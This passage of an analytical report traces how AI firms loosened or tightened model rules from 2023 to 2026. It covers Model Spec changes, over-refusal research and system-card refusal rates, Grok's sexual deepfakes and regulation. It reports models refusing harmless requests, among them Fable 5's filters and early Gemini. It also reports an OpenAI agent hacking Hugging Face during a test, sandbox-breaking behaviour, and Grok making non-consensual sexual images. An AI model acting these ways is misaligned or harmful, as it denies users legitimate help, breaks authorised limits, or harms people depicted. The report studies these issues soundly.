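Mowshowitz wrote that the change made him sad. He also passed on an assessment from Opus, an Anthropic model, that the change made no functional difference, given what users could already do. The older text supports this assessment well. The root rule applied only within a "scope of autonomy" agreed between the user and the model, which included the acceptable side effects. A user who told an agent to delete old files without asking had authorised the deletions under either version.

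The difference is clearer for strangers. A user can reasonably accept risks to his own files, but the old rule also required the model to avoid disrupting non-users, and no instruction could override that. Now an instruction can, unless it conflicts with another root rule, such as the one on illegal acts. For example, a user could tell an agent to send the same enquiry to 500 small hotels and disregard the inconvenience to them. This is probably legal, and the hotels would have to deal with the enquiries.

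Mowshowitz's reading is based only on comparing documents and on a second opinion from Opus, a rival company's model. Neither he nor Opus tested whether OpenAI's agents behave differently. OpenAI also kept part of the old rule at root level: the model should treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

Mowshowitz criticised two other changes. OpenAI now describes the purpose of root rules with less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on private information and breaches of the law. He thought this was worse, although he noted that most of the key elements were still present. OpenAI also removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which it described as deleting style guidance. He objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The deleted sections expressed an aspiration and did not set a minimum standard, since they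 were defaults that users could already override.

### Weapons and past attacks, 30 October 2026

A day after publishing the new Spec, OpenAI announced tighter rules on weapons and past mass attacks. It was facing lawsuits, as well as anger over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent content, but had not told the police because it did not think the account showed a credible and imminent threat.

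OpenAI's public Spec of October 2025 allows the company to refer a case to law enforcement, after human review, if there is "an imminent threat of serious physical harm" or a similarly severe danger to the public. The activity on the shooter's account came eight months before the attack, too early for the threat to count as imminent. The Spec also forbids the model to act as an "enforcer of laws or morality", for example by reporting people on its own initiative. There are good reasons for this, since a model that did so might call the police whenever a novelist described a murder. But it left the protection of potential victims to OpenAI's staff, and rules about what the model says could not have replaced a call to the police.

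Stricter rules on past attacks also affect students, journalists and crime writers, who ask about massacres for ordinary reasons. In February 2025 OpenAI had written that no idea is "inherently off limits for discussion", with an exception for significant harm to the user or others. The new rules widen that exception. If OpenAI applies them clumsily, they will cause new over-refusals, which it may later have to correct.

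Lawsuits and public anger explain this change much better than competition does. No rival forced it, and none of the large providers' products made it commercially attractive. The people it protects were not customers, and they had influence only because some of them, or their families, could go to court and to the press.

### When the text moves and the model doesn't

These are all changes to documents. OpenAI has repeatedly warned that its models lag behind the Spec, and a model can be more or less permissive than the Spec.

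In February 2025 OpenAI tested its models with difficult prompts that it had written, with the help of models and human experts, for each principle in the Spec. The newer models did much better than its best system of May 2024. OpenAI said that some of the difference might come from changes in policy, but it believed most came from better training. A policy change alone could raise a model's score. For example, a model that has always been willing to write an erotic scene fails a test based on the 2024 rules and may pass one based on the 2025 rules without having changed.

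OpenAI has since built a larger set of tests. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec a "north star" toward which the company keeps adjusting its systems. The tests are more informative than a policy document, but OpenAI is still assessing its own models. It has published its February 2025 prompts, so outsiders can at least repeat that earlier exercise.

Independent tests show that OpenAI's written rules and its models' behaviour can be only loosely connected. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which SpeechMap tested two months after the company embraced intellectual freedom, still refused more political requests than its early models, which had no Spec. GPT-5 gave more harmful replies than GPT-4o in Ford and colleagues' tests, although OpenAI had announced no general relaxation of its rules on harmful requests.

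CNA linked OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec to the scrutiny that followed the company's disclosure that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face during a test. Two root rules in the Spec in force at the time already prohibited hacking without explicit authorisation and required the model to treat its actions as real even in an evaluation. The testers may have authorised attacks on targets inside the test, but nobody had authorised one on an outside company.

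## Corrections of over-refusal at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI

AI companies usually describe a looser model as a correction of excessive caution, as Altman did with OpenAI's erotica plan. They are sometimes right, because ordinary safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. Outsiders can judge whether a company has corrected a fault or loosened a restriction if it publishes how often its model refuses both harmful and harmless requests.

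### Why safety training causes over-refusal

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective that training tries to minimise as:

L = α × (error on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on ordinary requests)

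The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1. A higher α makes the model harder to misuse but may make it less reliable at everything else.

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. One of the researchers' examples asks how to force open an office filing cabinet and steal confidential papers. The harmless version asks for the steps to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". If filing cabinets and office documents appear in training only alongside refusals, the model learns to refuse requests that mention them, including harmless ones.

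Xue and colleagues tested this on a version of Meta's Llama 3 that another developer had retrained not to refuse. At first it rejected 3.6% of such harmless twins. It rejected all of them after training on harmful requests alone (α = 1), and 71% with α at 0.2. When the researchers reworded the twins to be less like the originals, the 71% fell to 45%, which supports their explanation. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) adds that training on replies with a fixed template can encourage models to rely on surface patterns.

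### The two-rate test

Suppose a model scores how dangerous each request looks and refuses those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Plotting the two refusal rates against each other at every threshold gives a trade-off curve. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the usual movement along this curve, in which developers strengthen safety training and the model also refuses more harmless requests that look harmful.

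A model that better distinguishes the two kinds of request has a better curve. In the invented example below, the scores of harmless and harmful requests each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average scores are two points apart for the old model and three for the new one.

| Model | Threshold (harmless average = 0) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
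|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, strict | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| Old model, lenient | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| New model | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

A company that moves from the first row to the second has loosened its model, because the model makes fewer false refusals but gives more harmful answers. A company that moves from the first row to the third has corrected a fault. Moving from the second row to the third improves both rates.

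Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general training examples with 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful ones. The model's false refusals on a set of school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%, but it also answered more harmful requests, 8% instead of 1.4% on one benchmark. *FalseReject* (2025), by contrast, reports that reasoning models became much safer after training on its data and still refused almost no harmless requests.

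The test does not show a company's motives, since a company may correct a real fault only because customers are leaving. It also requires both rates to come from the same version of the same evaluation, which rules out many comparisons between companies' publications.

### OpenAI's safe completions

In August 2025, with GPT-5, OpenAI changed what its safety training rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's earlier models answered a request in full if it looked innocent and refused if it did not. For example, o3 gave detailed electrical specifications for igniting a firework compound when the question read like an engineering exercise. It refused to give the same information when the user asked more bluntly how to light the compound from a distance.

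Safe completion judges the reply instead:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores each run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. A full answer that seriously breaks OpenAI's content policy gets 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is safe but of little use, so it also gets close to 0. A reply that leaves out the dangerous figures but directs a professional to the relevant standards might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training favours that kind of reply.

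Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 broke the policy less often, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 points on malicious ones, and an automated grader rated its safe replies more helpful. They also trained two models that differed only in the method of safety training. The model trained with safe completion was again safer on ambiguous prompts, but it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. The researchers think these extra failures were probably less severe.

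OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illegal activity. Models used to refuse anything that closely resembled advice on wrongdoing. The new policy forbids replies that would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a question about how car thieves work can now get a broad overview. The automated safety grader applied OpenAI's own policy, so GPT-5's better score may partly reflect looser rules.

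The human reviewers are a better check because they did not see the policy. They judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour and rated 90% of GPT-5's replies safe, against 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%. On this evidence the change was a correction, although OpenAI ran the study itself and measured helpfulness, not false refusals.

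In contrast, Ford and colleagues at the data company Appen found that GPT-5 gave harmful replies more often than GPT-4o. The rate on text requests rose from 4% to 26%, but they describe the same change as a small fall in their summary, so its size is doubtful. Ford and colleagues used deliberately harmful requests, whereas OpenAI sampled ordinary traffic, so GPT-5 may have been safer than o3 in everyday use and still easier to misuse than GPT-4o.

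### Anthropic's two rates, 2023 to 2026

Unlike xAI, Anthropic once had a reputation for refusing too many requests. *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) promoted the model for its 200,000-token context window and lower rate of fabricated answers, but Claude 2.1 refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts in a test that Anthropic published in March 2024. The new Claude 3 models refused roughly a tenth or fewer.

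Anthropic now publishes both rates in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. One is the share of replies to requests that break its usage policy that did not help with the harm. The other, the false refusal rate, is the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that the model refused. Anthropic revises the tests between cards, so the table compares models only within one card. For instance, Anthropic reported a false refusal rate for Claude Opus 4.1 of 0.08% in August 2025 and 0.13% that November.

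| Card | Models compared | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Opus 4 → Opus 4.1 | 97.27% → 98.76% | 0.05% → 0.08% |
| 2026 | Opus 4.6 → Mythos Preview | 99.27% → 97.84% | 0.71% → 0.06% |
| September 2026, developer API | Opus 5 → Fable 5.1 | 96.34% → 94.67% | 0.09% → 0% |
| September 2026, claude.ai | Opus 5 → Fable 5.1 | 98.54% → 99.53% | 0.47% → 0.34% |

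Anthropic made Opus 4.1 safer, and the difference in false refusals was within the margin of error. Mythos Preview had fewer false refusals but also responded safely to fewer harmful requests, so by the two-rate test Anthropic had loosened it. *Section 8*, an outsider's summary of the model's card, attributes almost all of the decline in safety to illegal drugs, a new category in the test. Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of those requests, compared with fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6.

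The results for Fable 5.1 depend on where people use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model shows a loosening through the API, where false refusals were already near zero and unsafe replies rose from 3.7% to 5.3%. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, Fable 5.1 had lower rates of both than Opus 5, which is a correction. The difference comes from the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt. Developers have to write their own instructions for products they build on the API, although Anthropic also runs safeguards on the API that it left out of the test.

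Some of the decline in safety is hard to describe as harm. In one case Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely, and Anthropic, which grades strictly, counted the procedural detail as a failure. A drug worker might have given the same advice. Most of the gap concerned illegal drugs, which mainly put the user at risk. But targeted violence also contributed, and in longer conversations the model did worse than Mythos 5 on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism, which mostly endanger other people.

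Newer Anthropic models have moved in both directions on security work. In tests of its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model tested and refused malicious requests least often. This looks like a loosening, but Anthropic again tested the model without the filters that customers encounter.

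### Filters outside the test

These tests leave out Anthropic's classifiers, so a near-zero false refusal rate can be a poor guide to what customers experience. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that hand some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had tuned the filters conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

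Outside testers triggered the filters far more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, and that the filters mislabelled science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic's own test of the underlying model had found a false refusal rate of 0.01%. The two figures measure different things, and tasks written for an expert exam don't represent normal use, but scientists had good reason to complain.

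According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the new model addressed customer feedback on subjects including safeguards, price and data retention. The filters on Fable 5.1 wrongly blocked fewer requests than those on Fable 5 had at launch, and they allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Outside testing supports calling the change a correction. Testers hired by Anthropic spent about 74 hours trying to get working attack code out of the model and never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone, though in four sessions they assembled an exploit with help from a weaker model.

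Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the latest version on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing it triggered about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, this is the largest recent correction in the industry. However, a count of blocks does not show how many blocked requests were harmless, so the claim that this is a correction depends on the robustness tests.

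### Google after the Gemini images

Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people in February 2024, after users found that it tended not to draw white people even when they asked for Vikings, British kings or Nazi soldiers. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, said that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some innocuous prompts. Only this second fault was over-refusal, since the first was closer to changing the user's request without saying so.

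Gemini remained very cautious in the following weeks. In the test of five chatbots that Quartz published, it declined ten of the 20 questions and would not say where Gaza is. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI each declined the same three questions, and Grok declined none.

Google began to restore pictures of people that August, first to paying subscribers. It still barred photorealistic images of identifiable people and any depiction of children. In September 2024 it released new versions of Gemini 1.5 and said that they refused less. It also stopped applying its adjustable filters to these models by default, leaving developers to decide how much harassment, hate speech, sexual material and dangerous content to block. Mistral had left part of this decision to its customers from the start. Developers still could not switch off some of Google's protections, such as those against endangering children.

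In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the company's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash on Google's own safety tests, by 4.1% on text prompts and 9.6% on prompts containing images. Google attributed part of the increase to mistakes by its automated graders but acknowledged that the new model followed instructions more faithfully, including some it should not have. This counts as loosening under the two-rate test, even if Google only meant to make the model follow instructions better.

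### Meta's claims for Llama 4

Llama 2 did over-refuse, and Meta corrected this in steps. On the offensiveness task that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used, false refusals fell to 23% with Llama 3 8B and 6% with Llama 3.1 8B. When Meta described the Llama 3 models in detail in July 2024, it reported both how often they broke its safety rules and how often they falsely refused, as the two-rate test requires.

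When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised only the benefits of making the model more permissive. It said Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, and was about equally willing to answer from either political side. It also claimed Llama 4 showed a strong political lean about as often as Grok and half as often as Llama 3.3.

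Meta did not publish the questions or give a matching figure for harmful requests, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had also begun answering more of those. This matters less for contested opinions than it would for weapons, because a refusal to discuss immigration protects few people. Meta also compared itself with Grok, whose developer had made willingness to answer a selling point. The comparison is direct evidence that Meta was watching a more permissive rival, but weaker evidence that Grok caused the change, because politicians were demanding neutral chatbots in the same months.

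### Usage policies at Google and Anthropic

Google revised its prohibited use policy for generative AI in December 2024. The new version explicitly banned non-consensual intimate imagery and allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. It also stated that customers could use Google's models to make automated decisions in sensitive fields such as employment and housing if a human supervised them. Google said this had always been its rule. Some customers had evidently read the old text as a complete ban, so the clarification effectively loosened the rule for them and affected job applicants and tenants, who were not party to the contract.

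Anthropic loosened its usage policy in 2024 by allowing organisations to build products for minors on its models, with extra safeguards. In September 2025 it replaced its ban on all lobbying and campaign material with narrower bans on deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting voters or campaigns. Users had complained that the old ban also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. In the same revision Anthropic also tightened its rules on hacking and weapons, adding an explicit ban on high-yield explosives.

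Anthropic's old political rule protected the company from controversy as much as it protected voters. The new, narrower rule keeps the parts that matter most to third parties. For example, in Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 helped a simulated user with the messages for a social media campaign, but refused to write the coordinated posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people. Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, did worse than Opus 5 in Anthropic's longer test conversations about influence operations.

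## Sexual content: who followed Grok and what stopped them

By August 2025 xAI was selling a flirtatious companion and a "Spicy" video setting, and its large rivals had to decide whether to offer something similar. Grok produced sexual fiction for adults, such as role-play with an invented character, and also sexual pictures of real people, which no large rival set out to offer. OpenAI announced erotica and then dropped the plan, while Meta had allowed romantic role-play before xAI sold a companion.

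### ChatGPT's adult mode

In August 2025, a few weeks after xAI released Ani, Altman said on a podcast that he was proud OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. He admitted that such products could "juice growth", but thought they would conflict with the company's long-term goals. On 14 October he announced that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica from December.

Critics, including Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, objected at once. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He compared the plan to R-rated films and said that OpenAI would still forbid content that harms others. This is a good defence of an erotic story about invented characters, which harms nobody outside the conversation, but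 it works only if OpenAI can tell which users are adults.

OpenAI had started work on an age-prediction system in September 2025, after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued the company. The system estimates a user's age from the age they give and from their behaviour, such as the hours when the account is active. OpenAI began using it in ChatGPT in January 2026 and let adults wrongly classified as teenagers prove their age with a selfie.

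A system like this can lock out adults or let in minors, and reducing one error usually increases the other. The Next Web reported an error rate of about 10% in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that at one point the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, which could have let them open ChatGPT's adult mode.

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users.

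OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which the company had announced on the same day as the erotica, unanimously opposed adult mode at a meeting in January, according to the Journal. Its members feared that users would form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot, and one adviser warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". By March at least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, so OpenAI had legal as well as medical reasons to follow the council's advice.

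Engineers also found adult mode hard to build. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material, and when engineers used datasets that contained it, the models also produced scenarios involving bestiality and incest that were difficult to filter out. This looks like the reverse of over-refusal, because a model trained to permit one kind of content may also start producing similar but harmful content.

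Some employees doubted that the product suited a company whose stated mission is to benefit humanity. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times. The Next Web suggested the investors' objection may have been decisive. That is plausible, because smaller and less scrutinised companies already served the market for AI erotica and OpenAI was trying to win business customers.

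The Financial Times reported on 25 March 2026 that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. OpenAI announced the closure of Sora, its video app, the same week. The French magazine Lui's *Open AI enterre son projet de conversations érotiques avec l'IA* linked the decision to a plan to concentrate money and computing power on professional tools. It also mentioned a verdict against Instagram and YouTube over a teenager's depression. The verdict came on the day of the Financial Times report, too late to have caused the decision, though the trial may already have worried OpenAI.

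Competition with Grok and the smaller companion apps probably gave OpenAI a reason to offer erotica, but the company was also competing for business customers, which encouraged it to spend its money elsewhere.

OpenAI has not revived the plan. In September a column in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), noted that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT restricted erotica, although the Model Spec had allowed it in some contexts since February 2025.

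OpenAI has instead used age prediction to tighten its rules. On 18 August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17 with stricter limits on sexual and violent material, according to The Insider's *OpenAI запускает отдельную версию ChatGPT для подростков*. Mistaking a teenager for an adult is less serious here than it would have been with adult mode, because the teenager gets the ordinary ChatGPT, without erotica.

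Child-safety experts still complained that OpenAI had published no error rates, according to 24 Канал's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*. In October, Common Sense Media tested the teenage version and found that its protections did not work as promised (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026).

### Meta's companion chatbots

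Meta's case shows that a company could loosen its rules on sexual conversation without Grok's example. Participants at the 2023 Defcon hacking conference tested several companies' chatbots and found Meta's less likely than its rivals' to stray into sexual material. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation of April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was unhappy that his managers had been so cautious. Employees recalled him saying that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this.

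If they remembered it correctly, the remark is the most direct evidence of a competitive motive at any of these companies, although Zuckerberg was thinking of social networks. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards.

Meta made an exception for romantic role-play in its ban on explicit content. The Journal's reporters then found that its chatbots, some with licensed celebrity voices, would hold sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests contrived but stopped minors' accounts from using its main assistant for sexual role-play.

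In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The rules permitted a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation but prohibited it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, said the examples of permitted conversation with children were mistaken, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

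The document is stronger evidence than a chatbot's bad response in a test, because it shows that the company considered the question and put the wrong answer in writing.

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta made internal messages and meeting notes public in January 2026. In early 2024, Meta's child-safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots that posed as under-18s. According to the notes, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers, but he rejected parental controls and wanted less restrictive rules than his staff had proposed. Meta said New Mexico had chosen the documents selectively. It may have, but the notes are consistent with what employees told the Journal about pressure to loosen the rules.

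Meta tightened its rules only after outsiders learned about them. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the Reuters report, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies later that month. Meta then began training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. It kept romantic role-play available to adults.

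Meta's rules protected celebrities better than they protected children. For example, if a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift covering herself with her hands, the rules suggested responding with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. But Reuters soon found chatbots on Meta's platforms that impersonated celebrities without permission and produced pictures of them in lingerie. A Meta employee had made some of the chatbots. Meta blamed poor enforcement of its policies.

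### Companies that declined

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, publicly ruled out offering AI erotica on 23 October 2025, nine days after Altman's announcement. "That's just not a service we're going to provide", he said at a conference, and he predicted that other companies would build it. He had argued that summer against designing chatbots that seem conscious, and he regarded sexual avatars as part of the same danger.

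Microsoft gave up little by refusing, since it sells mainly to businesses, whose managers are unlikely to want an assistant that flirts with staff. It was also OpenAI's largest commercial partner and benefited from OpenAI's success. Still, Suleyman made the commitment publicly, so reversing it would be embarrassing.

Google and Anthropic both kept the bans on sexually explicit material already in their usage policies. Google's policy forbids content made for pornography or sexual gratification, with exceptions such as art and education. Anthropic's ban is broader and covers erotic fiction. Like Microsoft, the two companies chose not to match xAI, even though adult entertainment was an obvious market.

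### Pressure on Grok

xAI released what its rivals would not, and governments and courts then tried to restrain it. The first restriction, however, was a paywall. On 9 January 2026 X limited image requests to Grok's account to paying subscribers, whose names and card details it held. Other users could still edit pictures in the standalone Grok app. The British prime minister's office complained that X had made the creation of unlawful images a premium service. A payment record may help the police to find an offender, but it does nothing to stop him from making the picture.

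#### National blocks

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day. The Philippines did the same within a week. All three restored access between 21 January and 1 February, after the company promised safeguards.

On 14 January xAI announced filters to stop Grok from undressing real people. By then two countries had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, had opened an investigation. California's attorney general had announced another earlier that day. The timing suggests that governments forced the change, since X had spent the previous two weeks mostly threatening to ban users, but it doesn't show which government mattered most.

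#### Britain

Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Nine months after that report, Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law. In an October update, it said that it had gathered extensive evidence and would now judge whether X had met its duties (Ofcom, 2026). If it finds grounds to believe that X failed, it must issue a provisional view and let the company respond before making a final decision.

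Ofcom could investigate pictures shared on X but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act covers chatbots only in part. The company restricted that service anyway after talks with the regulator, and in January it blocked users from making or viewing images there of real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis.

It later blocked people with British internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornography with Grok's image generator, and from having explicit conversations with Ani and the other companions. Ofcom also found that unverified accounts could reach some pornography on X itself, which X fixed during the investigation.

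Ofcom obtained substantial changes without a fine, including from a service that it could not fully regulate. The changes are less secure than a legal ruling would be, because the Act gives them no clear basis for the standalone service and users can easily evade a filter by internet address with software that disguises their location.

The filters xAI introduced in January did not work reliably. Reuters reporters found afterwards that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when told that the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

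#### The European Union and France

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation was still open in early December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

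X could argue that Grok belongs to a separate service. Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that the law required X to assess it either way. Her argument is strong for the Grok account that posted pictures on X, but harder to make for the standalone app. If the Commission accepts X's argument, any platform could keep a risky feature out of its reports by assigning it to a sister company.

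French police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of a criminal investigation that began with X's algorithms and grew to include Grok's deepfakes. Le Monde reported in March that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. Prosecutors have not proved this, but if true, it would be an unusually clear case of a company profiting from removing a protection for other people.

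#### American states and private lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered xAI on 16 January to stop making and distributing illegal sexual images. A week later 35 attorneys general sent the company a joint letter. New Mexico, Virginia and Oregon went to court during the year, and no judge has yet ruled on their main claims.

Private plaintiffs were faster. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over sexualised images of her, and three teenagers from Tennessee filed a proposed class action in March. Plaintiffs have since accused xAI of training its model on child abuse material and of omitting "industry-standard guardrails". The guardrail claim may be easier to prove than the training claim, because a court can compare Grok with competing products that refused the same requests.

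Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. Britain has a similar rule, while EU law sets no fixed deadline, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). These deadlines limit how long an image stays up, but the victim still has to find it.

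#### App stores

Apple and Google could have hurt xAI more quickly than any court, because most people install X and Grok from their stores, whose rules forbid sexually exploitative apps. On 9 January three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove both apps until X had fixed the problem, but the apps remained available.

### The EU ban on AI-made intimate images

The Grok scandal led directly to the EU's new ban. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no such rule. The Council, which represents member states, added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament added an equivalent, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fifty-seven members of the Parliament had pressed for it, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). The two institutions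 reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

The AI Act now forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the clause in full, along with a parallel one on child sexual abuse material.

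A general-purpose model such as Grok can break the rule even though its maker built it for other purposes. Paul, Weiss explains in *Next stop on the digital omnibus* that the ban covers a system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. Grok's record would make it hard for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, to call such images unforeseeable. The standard of reasonable measures is less strict than the duty Euronews (2026) described, which was to build permanent blocks into the software, and it leaves regulators to decide how many failures are too many.

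The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million.

The ban's wording may not cover much of what Grok made. More than half of the pictures that Bouchaud sampled showed people in minimal clothing, but a picture of a real woman in a bikini does not obviously show "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities". The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, may settle this. For now, SpaceXAI's block on revealing clothing appears to cover more than the law does, so the company could narrow it without necessarily breaking the ban.

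National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). App stores may therefore face the pressure that the American senators failed to apply.

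The EU ban on AI nudification tools had a weak start. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper way to enforce the rules. Nine of the ten largest nudification sites were still online on the day the ban began. The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth site, which had apparently gone offline, was subject to Estonian law.

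A fine based on turnover is more likely to worry a company like SpaceXAI, which has offices and customers in Europe, than the anonymous owner of an offshore site. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Only eight of the 50 appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For many of the others, the researchers found only search results or pages that advertised a nudification tool beside the politician's portrait. They want the EU to extend the ban to these gateway pages and to the misuse of open-weight models, which people can run without a website that a regulator could close.

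### Which protections held

The table separates the protections for other people and for children from the limits on adults' fiction.

| | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Banned | Banned, but celebrity chatbots made some | Banned in part, but made in huge numbers until January 2026 and sometimes since |
| Children | Sexual content about minors banned without exception | "Sensual" chat with child users allowed until August 2025 | Abuse images banned, but Grok made some |
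| Fiction for adults | Allowed by the Spec in some contexts, restricted in ChatGPT | Romantic role-play allowed | Sold as a feature, restricted in Britain |

OpenAI and Google continued to block sexualized edits of photographs of real people while Grok was producing them. Reuters gave ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama the prompts that had worked on Grok, or nearly identical ones, and all three declined. Altman's October 2025 plan did not include pictures of real people. xAI's looser image editor drew a great deal of attention, but none of these rivals loosened theirs to match.

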